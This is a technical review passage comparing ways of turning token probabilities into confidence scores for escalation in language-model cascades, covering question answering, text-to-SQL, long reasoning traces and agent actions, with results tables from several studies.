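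To measure a phrase's importance, they removed it from the answer and used a separate answer-checking model to judge whether the shortened answer still matched the original. If the question is which planet is called the Red Planet and the answer is "Mars is the Red Planet", removing "Mars" loses the answer, but removing "is" changes little. They then divided the phrase's importance equally among its tokens.

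Suppose the answer is five tokens long, "Mars" has a probability of 0.30 and the other four each have 0.98. The geometric mean is 0.77. If "Mars" gets all the importance, its exponent is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the score is 0.48. In a 100-token answer its exponent would still be just over 0.5, compared with 0.01 in the geometric mean, so "Mars" would still strongly affect the score. The method therefore relies on the importance values being right.

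Removing phrases one at a time would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a helper model with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importance in one pass. It adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter model. Across five models and three sets of factual questions, the AUROC was on average 0.028 higher than with the geometric mean. The gain reached 0.058 on TriviaQA but was only 0.005 on a set of 415 medical questions, where answers often ran to several sentences.

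Another test is consistent with the earlier finding that uncertainty is concentrated at the start of a name. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, assigning all of a phrase's importance to its least certain token worked as well as dividing it among the phrase's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.751. Assigning it all to the most certain token lowered the AUROC to 0.699, slightly below that of the plain geometric mean.

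*Lowest Span Confidence* compared the two methods and found an average AUROC of 0.799 for the lowest pair and 0.641 for MARS. Most of the gap came from SQuAD and CoQA, where the marking may favour scores that fall with length and the helper model didn't see the passage containing the answer. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the lowest pair averaged 0.823 and MARS 0.766, though MARS was slightly ahead on TriviaQA for two of the four models.

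Lin and colleagues get the weights from the first model itself. After the model has answered, a second prompt asks it whether the answer is correct. Their method, contextualised sequence likelihood, ignores the verdict and reads off the attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier token at a given step. If $a_i$ is the attention on answer token $i$ just before the verdict, the score is

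$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}), \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{a_1 + \cdots + a_n}.$$

The weights change with the question. For the same sentence about the Moon landing, asking when it happened moves attention towards the date, and asking who took part moves it towards the names.

A model has many attention heads, which each compute their own attention values, and many of them track things like grammar. Lin and colleagues tried every head on 1,000 questions with marked answers and averaged the ten whose weights gave the highest AUROC. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,600.

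The method beat both the product and the geometric mean in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from less than 0.01 to nearly 0.06. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, from 0.711 to 0.767. Choosing the heads on CoQA instead reduced the gain on Natural Questions to less than 0.02, so the labelled questions should resemble the ones the cascade will handle.

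The method adds only one short pass over the question and answer. Getting the attention values it needs is harder, because hosted models generally return token probabilities at most. The method therefore suits a cascade whose first model runs on the operator's own machines. MARS needs only the token probabilities and the text, so it also works with a hosted model.

### The first answer token

For short factual answers, most of the doubt may appear at the very first token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only that position, but look at the whole spread of alternatives there. They skip spaces, punctuation and set prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable tokens, and rescale their probabilities $\tilde{p}_1, \dots, \tilde{p}_{100}$ to add up to 1. The score is

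$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} \tilde{p}_j \ln \tilde{p}_j.$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. It does not estimate the chance that the answer is right. A model that splits its probability evenly between two first tokens scores 0.85, and one that splits it evenly among ten scores 0.50, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept an answer with little better than an even chance of being right.

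Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. The score computed from the first answer alone had an average AUROC of 0.820. Drawing ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning with the first gave 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation to generate. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is fair to conclude that the single-answer score matched the agreement score. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that they mostly reflect the same uncertainty.

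A score from one position has no built-in dependence on length. It was slightly lower for longer answers, but wrong answers tend to be longer, and adjusting for this almost removed the correlation on PopQA. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models.

The experiments didn't include the product, the minimum or the geometric mean, so they don't show whether the first token beats the other scores that take little compute. The method also needs more data from the interface than the minimum does. It uses the probabilities of 100 candidate tokens, though only at one position, whereas Bouchard requested 15.

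The first-token score's main weakness is that it misses uncertainty that appears later in the answer. If the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the score is the probability of "The", which doesn't measure confidence in the city. Asking for only the answer avoids this, but some possible answers share a first token. A model that gives similar probabilities to John Adams and John Quincy Adams may still give "John" a high probability. The first-token score would then be high, while the minimum would fall at the next token, where the names differ.

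## When the product is the better score

The product has a length bias, but it also has a theoretical justification that the other scores lack. When the two were compared on database queries, the product outperformed the minimum in all eight cases.

### The zero-one argument

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) justifies using the product, starting from scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

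A scoring rule becomes a measure of a model's uncertainty in three steps:

1. Treat the model's distribution over complete outputs as the forecast.
2. Draw one output at random from that same distribution and treat it as the outcome.
3. Calculate the expected loss.

The result depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, and its expected value is the entropy of the distribution over all possible outputs. Nobody can calculate this entropy exactly for a language model, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Methods based on entropy therefore estimate it from several sampled outputs.

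Under the zero-one rule, the loss is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most likely output, and 1 otherwise. Write $y^*$ for the most likely output. A random draw matches it with probability $p(y^* \mid x)$, so the expected loss is

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The zero-one uncertainty is 0.5. If the other half of the probability were spread over a hundred strings, the zero-one uncertainty would still be 0.5, but the entropy would rise from 0.94 to about 3.0.

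By the chain rule, the probability of the most likely string, $p(y^* \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. If each answer is the model's most likely string, ranking answers by this product is the same as ranking them by zero-one uncertainty.

The full derivation includes a second kind of uncertainty, which arises because other parameter settings might fit the training data equally well and give different probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues define this part but leave it out of their score, since estimating it would mean averaging over possible models. Their score covers only the uncertainty within one given model.

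Finding the exact most likely string is also impractical, so they use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. They call the negative logarithm of the product of the greedy answer's token probabilities G-NLL. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", two continuations have a probability of 0.5 each, and after "B", one continuation has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding picks "A" and produces a string with probability 0.30, but the most likely string starts with "B" and has probability 0.38. In simulations with 20 possible tokens and strings of four tokens, greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate of the highest string probability, while estimates of the entropy still varied a lot after several samples.

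The argument doesn't cover randomly sampled answers, which many chat systems produce. On TriviaQA, the product separated right answers from wrong ones significantly less well for a single sampled answer than for the greedy answer. A cascade that relies on this argument should therefore use greedy decoding for its first model.

### Results on question answering

Aichberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion), each before and after instruction tuning. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. The models answered each question with a short phrase and, separately, with a full sentence. The competing methods drew ten outputs per question and used them to estimate some form of entropy.

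These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models and three datasets:

| Answer format | Grading method | Product | Best sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Word overlap | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Short phrase | Language model | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| Full sentence | Language model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

Across all 18 combinations of model, format and grading method, the product averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best sampling method. The product came first in 13 of the 18. Three of its five losses were with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the model most like a deployed assistant. The leads were small, but the product needed one output instead of ten.

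They also measured accuracy after discarding the least certain 20% of answers, which is similar to escalating those answers in a cascade. The remaining answers were right 72.9% of the time with the product and 72.0% with the best sampling method.

Length normalisation made the score worse in all 18 combinations. On average, AUROC fell by about 0.01 for short phrases and 0.07 for full sentences. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama without instruction tuning, AUROC on full sentences fell from 0.649 to 0.532, close to guessing. Aichberger and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, and also object that the normalised value no longer approximates the quantity they derived.

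The minimum also avoids dilution, but their comparison didn't include it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, from the same research group, ranked 14 scores, including the minimum, on question-answering datasets. With grades averaged over several language-model judges, the product was among the best three scores in 37.5% of cases, and the minimum and perplexity in 12.5% each. Answer length alone was among the best three in 31% of cases, so some of the product's success may have come from its dependence on length.

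### Confidence in a string is not confidence in its truth

The zero-one argument concerns how likely the model is to write a particular string. If the training data repeats a mistake many times, the model can write it with a probability near 1, so the zero-one uncertainty is near 0 even though the answer is wrong. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

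The argument also leaves out meaning. The same zero-one rule, applied to meanings instead of strings, gives one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. In the example about France, this is 0.1 instead of 0.5, which describes the model's doubt about the capital much better. Aichberger and colleagues also derive this version, but estimating it takes several outputs, which removes the saving from using only one.

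One of their results fits this criticism. If the probability of the most likely string were the right quantity, searching harder for that string should help. They repeated the tests with beam search, keeping five partial answers at each step. The AUROC hardly changed for short phrases, but for full sentences it fell for all six models, by 0.045 on average. Beam search also changed the answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the score alone. But a wider search favours short strings, as Murray and Chiang found in translation, and the probability of a more likely sentence isn't necessarily a better guide to whether the sentence is true.

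The theory doesn't require the zero-one rule either. The logarithmic rule is also proper and leads to entropy. The zero-one rule is more closely linked to escalation, because $1-p$ is also the expected loss from answering in Chow's rule, where $p$ is the chance that the chosen label is right. For written answers, the two quantities agree if the model's probabilities are accurate and exactly one string counts as right. Prose answers rarely have only one right string. Database queries come closer, but they can often be written in several ways too.

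### The product against the minimum on database queries

*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) provides the fullest comparison. It studies systems that turn a question about a database into a SQL query, using two standard benchmarks, Spider (1,034 questions about 20 databases) and BIRD (1,534 harder questions about 11 databases). An OpenAI model and CodeS, an open model built for SQL, wrote the queries. A query counted as right if it returned the same result as the reference query, ignoring row and column order.

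Four open models then assigned a probability to every token of each query. Ramachandran and Sarawagi combined these probabilities in four ways: the product, the minimum, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean. These are the AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Source of probabilities | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.785 | 0.689 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
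| Spider | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.797 | 0.655 | 0.580 | 0.603 |
| Spider | CodeS 7B | 0.746 | 0.636 | 0.539 | 0.541 |
| Spider | Codestral 22B | 0.788 | 0.663 | 0.598 | 0.606 |
| BIRD | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.746 | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| BIRD | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| BIRD | CodeS 7B | 0.730 | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.618 |
| BIRD | Codestral 22B | 0.757 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.705 |

The product came first in every row, ahead of the minimum by 0.08 to 0.14. The minimum was second on Spider, but on BIRD it came last for three of the four models. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, who made the weakest-link argument for programs, had compared the minimum only with the mean. On Spider, the minimum does beat the mean, as they found, but the product beats both.

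The set-up may have put the minimum at a disadvantage. In most cases, the model supplying the probabilities hadn't written the query, and the experiment with GPT-3 and LLaMA showed that this can make the minimum a much worse score. CodeS allows a partial check because it also wrote some of the queries. The product led by about as much with CodeS's probabilities as with the other models', so the mismatch probably doesn't fully explain its lead.

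Ramachandran and Sarawagi also converted the raw scores to calibrated probabilities, using either isotonic regression or Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve. They split the data into five parts that shared no databases, fitted the curve on one part and tested it on the other four, then repeated this for each part. With Llama 8B and Platt scaling, the calibration error on Spider was 0.102 for the product and 0.120 for the minimum. On BIRD, the product had the largest error of the four scores, 0.083, and the geometric mean had the smallest, 0.064.

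The product's advantage was therefore mainly in ranking, and the rescaling left the ranking alone. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the rescaled confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both ranking and calibration. After isotonic regression, it was best for the product in all eight rows. (How far one curve suits different databases is a matter for the section on thresholds.)

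Two methods that need more compute gave mixed results. One asked a model whether the query was correct and used the probability of its verdict as the score. With Llama 8B, this had an AUROC of 0.489 on Spider, no better than guessing, but with Llama 70B it reached 0.804 on Spider and 0.796 on BIRD, higher than the product. If the first model is small, the product is a better choice than asking for a verdict.

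To correct for some questions being harder than others, the other method asked for ten alternative queries and subtracted the product of the best one that gave a different result. With CodeS's probabilities, the AUROC stayed at about 0.75 on Spider and fell from 0.730 to 0.701 on BIRD.

### Conflicting results for longer queries

Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, compared the product with the arithmetic mean on the same two benchmarks. They took the probabilities from the models that wrote the queries (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder), as a cascade would.

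They also tested a version of each score that takes account of SQL's rules. It leaves out tokens that can't break a query, such as extra spaces and the optional word AS. It also adds together the probabilities of equivalent choices, such as "SELECT" and "select", or two ways of writing "not equal". These are the AUROCs averaged over the four models:

| Benchmark | Product | Arithmetic mean | Product, SQL-aware | Arithmetic mean, SQL-aware |
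|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.729 | 0.643 |
| BIRD | 0.712 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.800 |

The product won for every model on Spider, and the mean won for every model on BIRD, with or without the SQL rules. The BIRD result contradicts the earlier study, in which the product beat the arithmetic mean with all four sets of probabilities.

Entezari Maleki and colleagues attribute the reversal to length. About 83% of the BIRD queries were in their longest group (more than about 25 tokens), compared with 19% of the Spider queries. They argue that in long queries, many slightly uncertain tokens make the product too low. Length can't be the full explanation, because Ramachandran and Sarawagi used the same benchmark. The two studies differ in which models wrote the queries and whether those models also supplied the probabilities. The product's advantage over the minimum on SQL therefore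 rests on one study, and its advantage over the mean is doubtful for long queries.

The figures above leave out queries that the database couldn't run. On BIRD, including them lowered GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.724 to 0.573 for the product and from 0.749 to 0.630 for the mean, so the model must often have given high probabilities to queries that didn't work. A cascade for SQL should try to run each query first and escalate any that fail, whatever their score.

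### Why queries may suit the product

Most tokens in a query can cause an error, because a wrong table, column, comparison sign or value usually changes the result. Small doubts therefore add up, as they did for the serial number copied from a poor scan. For example, one query might have five column names with a probability of 0.9 each and another a single name at 0.8, with all other tokens certain. The first query is more likely to be wrong, because its product is 0.59 and the second's is 0.8, but the first has the higher minimum.

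Longer queries also tend to be harder, because they join more tables and apply more conditions, so some of the product's decline with length is justified. The two benchmarks fit this pattern. BIRD's queries are longer than Spider's, and the OpenAI model in the first study got 43% right on BIRD and 78% on Spider. CodeS got 20% and 59%.

A third possible reason is that queries share a fixed form. Entezari Maleki and colleagues give an example of a correct query whose first token, "SELECT", had a probability of only 0.20. If every query began with such a token, the token would multiply every product by 0.20 without changing their order. The minimum, however, would be 0.20 for every query without a less probable token, so those queries would tie.

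Like any uncertain opening, the same token would also lower the geometric mean more for short queries than for long ones, even though short queries are usually easier. This would help explain why averages did so badly on Spider, where short queries are common.

Results on other code give the product some support. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* graded solutions to practical Python problems with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. The two scores that seemed to do well on the longer programs were the product and EigenScore, which compares the model's internal representations of several outputs. But no score was best on every type of task.

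### Graders that favour short answers

Some of the evidence for the product is weaker than it looks because researchers graded the answers with word-overlap metrics. These metrics penalise extra words, and the product also falls with each extra token. Santilli and colleagues proved that a bias shared by the score and the grader distorts the AUROC, whereas random grading errors affect all scores alike.

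If right and wrong answers are equally common and a grader marks 10% of them wrongly at random, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same formula, so with enough data the scores stay in the same order.

Grading errors related to answer length behave differently, because they can raise the product's measured AUROC. Suppose there are four equally large groups of answers: short and right, long and right, short and wrong, long and wrong. The product is 0.8 for every short answer and 0.2 for every long one, so it contains no information about correctness and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer wrong but grades the short ones correctly, all the answers marked right have a product of 0.8, while two thirds of those marked wrong have a product of 0.2, so the measured AUROC is 0.83.

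Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with four models of about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The researchers kept the answers and their uncertainty values fixed and changed only the grading method. This changed how the eight scores ranked, and the product and perplexity were among those that moved most.

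Qwen2.5-7B wrote the 450 answers used in the comparison with human judgements mentioned earlier, in response to questions from three datasets. Four annotators judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, without using their own knowledge. The graders that agreed best with the annotators were a large language model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent.

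The next measure was a version of word overlap that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer. It doesn't penalise extra words, but it gives full marks to an answer that lists several guesses including the right one. Language-model judges also have weaknesses, and Santilli and colleagues recommend checking them against human judgments before using them on a new task.

The choice of grader can change which score seems best. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that choosing the most favourable grader for each score raised the product's share of top-three places from 37.5% to 68.8%, and the minimum's from 12.5% to 50%. Some noise remains even when the grader is chosen without bias. With a single language-model judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it.

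This somewhat weakens the question-answering results for the product. Its average lead over the best sampling method was 0.018 when short answers were graded by word overlap, but only 0.010 when they were graded by a language model. The case against length normalisation is less affected, because the largest losses were on full-sentence answers, which a language model had graded.

The SQL results avoid this particular flaw because the grader runs each query and checks what it returns, so a long query and a short one that return the same rows get the same mark. The grader can still accept a wrong query whose result happens to match. Entezari Maleki and colleagues list one query as correct although it counts blood-test results above 250, while the reference query counts patients with a result of 250 or more. The two can give different numbers if a patient has several high results or a result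 of exactly 250. Accidental matches may be more common for some kinds of query than others.

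## Reasoning traces and agent actions

Most tokens in a database query can cause an error, which may be why the product does well there. By contrast, many tokens in a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, affect only the phrasing, and a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Agents are models that carry out tasks through actions such as searches, clicks and commands. They produce a series of separate texts, so a score also has to combine probabilities within each action and then across actions.

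### One weak step among 5,000 tokens

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token reasoning trace, trace A. In it, 4,500 tokens have a probability of 0.99. Another 490 have a probability of 0.5 because two phrasings were equally good, and the other ten have a probability of 0.05 because the model could have started a paragraph or approached the problem in many ways.

Trace B is the same as trace A, except that the one token that decides the answer, perhaps a plus or minus sign, has a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.99. Trace C is trace A with 100 more tokens of ordinary reasoning, 90 with a probability of 0.99 and 10 with a probability of 0.5.

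| Trace | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ | 0.9204 | 0.05 |
| B, with a doubtful deciding step | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸² | 0.9200 | 0.05 |
| C, slightly longer | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.9205 | 0.05 |

All three products are effectively zero, and trace C has the lowest, though it is no more doubtful than trace A. The minimum is the same for all three because it comes from a free choice of direction. The geometric mean ranks trace B last, but only by 0.0004, and four more places with two equally good phrasings would lower the mean by more than that.

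Tuning the threshold doesn't make the minimum work on long traces. Even if each token of a right answer had only a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, fewer than 1% of right 5,000-token traces would pass. The product for 10,000 tokens of this kind would be about 10⁻³⁶⁰, which is too small for the usual 64-bit number format, so software that multiplies the probabilities directly would give every such answer a score of exactly zero. Adding logprobs instead avoids this problem.

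### Scoring the action instead of the reasoning

One option is to score only the short text that follows the reasoning. But trace B could still end in a wrong result to which the model assigned a probability near 1, as Ma and colleagues warned about mathematical answers.

The results for agents are more encouraging. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that checks at every step whether to escalate. A small model first reasons about the situation, then picks a command from a list in a separate call. If the command looks too uncertain, a large model reasons from scratch and picks the command instead.

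To find out which text to score, they ran the small model Qwen3-80B through 100 episodes of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. GPT-5.2 then judged each of the 2,411 steps and marked 856 as mistakes, such as searching the same place again for no reason. These are the AUROCs for separating good steps from mistakes:

| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
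| Product | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Geometric mean | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |

All three scores worked better when computed on the action than on the reasoning. The product's performance dropped the least on the reasoning, possibly because the product falls with length and the small model wrote more when it was struggling.

Piatrashyn and colleagues then tested the whole cascade on 400 ALFWorld episodes, with thresholds set to give about five escalations per episode. The geometric mean escalated best overall. These are its results with GPT-5.2 as the large model:

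| Who chose the commands | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68% | $9.22 |
| Cascade, escalating at random | 77% | $14.15 |
| Cascade, escalating by geometric mean | 81% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78% | $45.21 |

GPT-5.2 made 1,447 decisions in the geometric-mean cascade, about 15% as many as it made alone. The success rates have standard deviations of one to three percentage points, so the cascade matched GPT-5.2 but did not clearly beat it.

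Random escalation produced most of the improvement. An agent stuck in a loop may benefit from almost any outside decision, so the choice of score may matter less than it does for single answers. On MiniGrid, a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the same two models completed 95% of tasks with either the product or the geometric mean, and 93% with random escalation. The experiments didn't include the minimum.

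In ALFWorld, most escalations came late in an episode, because the small model grew less certain the longer it followed a bad course of action. Late escalations cost more because the prompt contains the whole history so far. This is why the geometric-mean cascade cost more than the random one, even with the same number of large-model calls or slightly fewer.

### The least confident stretch of a trace

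Some systems have to score the reasoning itself, for example to stop a bad trace before it finishes. Averaging over windows is a compromise between the minimum and the whole-trace average. *Lowest Span Confidence* uses windows of a few words, while *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2,000 tokens.

Their basic quantity isn't the token probability. At position $i$, they take the $k$ most probable tokens, with probabilities $P_i(1), \dots, P_i(k)$, and compute

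$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P_i(j).$$

This is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give 1.10. Fu and colleagues average $C_i$ over overlapping windows, called groups, and score the trace in one of three ways:

- Lowest group confidence is the value of the least confident window.
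- Bottom 10% group confidence is the mean of the least confident tenth of the windows.
- Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

They argue that averaging confidence over a whole trace can hide a breakdown partway through, and that such breakdowns often show up as repeated low-confidence words like "wait" and "however".

They tested the scores on voting, not escalation. A model wrote 512 traces for each problem, and the most common final answer won. The confidence scores gave some traces more weight or removed them from the vote. On HMMT 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-8B's token counts work out at about 29,000 per trace. These are the percentages of problems answered correctly:

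| Method | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 58.1 | 51.9 | 78.9 |
| Plain vote | 69.6 | 63.3 | 92.9 |
| Vote weighted by whole-trace average | 69.9 | 63.3 | 92.9 |
| Best tenth by bottom 10% confidence | 79.5 | 63.3 | 90.5 |
| Best tenth by tail confidence | 83.9 | 62.9 | 88.9 |

Keeping only the highest-confidence tenth of traces helped DeepSeek-8B a great deal, did nothing for Qwen3-32B and hurt GPT-OSS-120B. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong reasoning. The table doesn't show that window scores beat the whole-trace average, because the average was used only to weight votes, not to remove traces. When window scores were used to remove just a tenth of the traces, they too left the HMMT results almost unchanged.

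The system can also use the lowest group confidence to stop a trace early. It writes 16 full traces, sets a threshold from them, and abandons any later trace as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below the threshold. With the stricter of two settings, this cut the number of tokens by 44% to 85% across three models and four competitions, while accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 percentage points.

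A cascade could use the same idea to escalate partway through a trace and avoid generating the rest. The voting experiments are only indirect evidence that this would work, because they compare traces for the same problem and set a new threshold for each problem. A cascade has to compare traces across different problems, and some subjects may simply involve more uncertain wording.

A long window also can't pick out a single decisive token. In trace B, the deciding token would lower the geometric mean of a 2,048-token window by only about 0.001. Window scores detect long stretches of confusion, and the right length depends on the task. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64-token windows for problems that needed less reasoning. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varied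 the window length for the bottom 10% score and found that score more sensitive to such choices than a model trained on the whole sequence of confidence values.

### Counting tokens instead of multiplying probabilities

Another approach is to multiply the probabilities of only the important tokens in a trace. An earlier method, UQAC, finds these tokens by using attention to work back from the answer to the tokens it depended on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Probability Is Not Enough* whether those probabilities mattered at all.

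One experiment kept the tokens UQAC selected but replaced their probabilities with a single constant $c$, the same for all of a model's traces on a dataset. With $S$ selected tokens, the score becomes $c^S$, which depends only on the number of tokens. Calibration generally improved, so much of the benefit of multiplying seems to have come from counting the selected tokens.

Li and colleagues then looked for something better to count. In their method, Divergent Token Confidence, two models read the same trace and each gives its own distribution for the next token at every position. The method counts the positions where the distributions differ by more than a set threshold, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $m$ is the count, the confidence is

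$$\max(0.95 - 0.09m,\ 0.05).$$

Three strong disagreements give 0.68, and ten or more give 0.05. A second version raises the trace's arithmetic mean probability to the power $m + 4$. With a mean of 0.93 and three disagreements, it gives 0.93⁷, or about 0.60.

They tested eight open models on four sets of mathematical problems. These are the averages:

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
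| Scores over the whole trace (geometric mean, arithmetic mean, entropy) | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Disagreement count | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Count combined with arithmetic mean | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The count alone greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the ranking, and the ranking matters more for a cascade with a tuned threshold. Combining the count with the mean probability improved both. The comparison did not include the minimum or the product over the whole trace.

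For Qwen2.5-7B, the arithmetic mean had a calibration error of about 0.45 both on a benchmark where the model was right 76% of the time and on one where it was right 13% of the time. A score close to 1 for every answer would normally have an error of about 0.2 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Li and colleagues' test samples therefore probably contained about as many right answers as wrong ones, and anyone using a cascade with a different mix would have to refit the formula.

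The model's stated confidence often gave a better ranking than the count. On one set of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for the count. For this model, both distributions came from other models. The stated confidence was badly calibrated, but raising it to a power that grew with the count cut the calibration error from 0.41 to 0.06 and left the ranking almost unchanged.

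### Combining scores over a series of actions

For an agent, the minimum can mean two things: the least probable token anywhere in the series, or the lowest score of any one action. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, tested the least probable token. Their agents sampled several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

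| Task | What was scored | Minimum | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Whole series of actions | 33 | 30 | 17 |
| Computer commands | One command | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| Household chores | One action | 10 | 17 | 13 |

The minimum did best only when the score covered a whole series of actions. Wang and colleagues think this is because the actions depend on one another. But each result comes from one run on 50 tasks or fewer, so the gap between 33% and 30% means little.

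Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, studied the score of each action. They ran five models on four sets of tasks that involve tools and conversation, such as changing an airline booking, and scored every action by its product, its geometric mean or an entropy measure. To score the whole series, they used the first action, the last, the average or the lowest. These are the AUROCs for predicting success from the products, averaged over the five models:

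| Tasks | First action | Last action | Average | Lowest | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Airline | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Telecom | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Retail | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The last column uses the probability of "True" when the model is asked afterwards whether it succeeded. On three of the four sets, this score was clearly better than any way of combining the products.

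The geometric mean was just as erratic. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest geometric mean of any action had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where escalating the least confident cases would have been much worse than choosing at random. Of the 240 AUROCs for scores based on token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these could be noise because the samples were small, with only 50 airline tasks. But 21 had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5, and chance would produce only about six if every true value were 0.5.

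King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, repeated the comparison on harder work: fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks with supplied instructions (SkillsBench). The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and a separate model, Qwen-3.8 27B, supplied the token probabilities. The first three columns of results are AUROCs, and the last is the calibration error averaged over the three benchmarks:

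| Score | Software | Office | Long tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, first action | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Product, last action | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Product, average | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Product, lowest | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Geometric mean, first action | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean, last action | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
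| Geometric mean, average | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean, lowest | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

King and colleagues call the product scores nearly useless. Harder tasks led to longer actions, and the probability model was at least somewhat uncertain about these actions, so the products were all close to zero. Scoring every case as zero gives a calibration error equal to the success rate, which averaged 54%.

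The product was no worse than the geometric mean for deciding which cases to escalate first, though neither was reliable. The lowest product had the highest average AUROC of the eight scores, at 0.57. The geometric mean of the last action looked well calibrated on the software tasks, with an error of 0.10, but only because nearly every case scored close to 0.7 and the agents succeeded 73% of the time. Its AUROC on those tasks was 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

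### Multiplying claims instead of tokens

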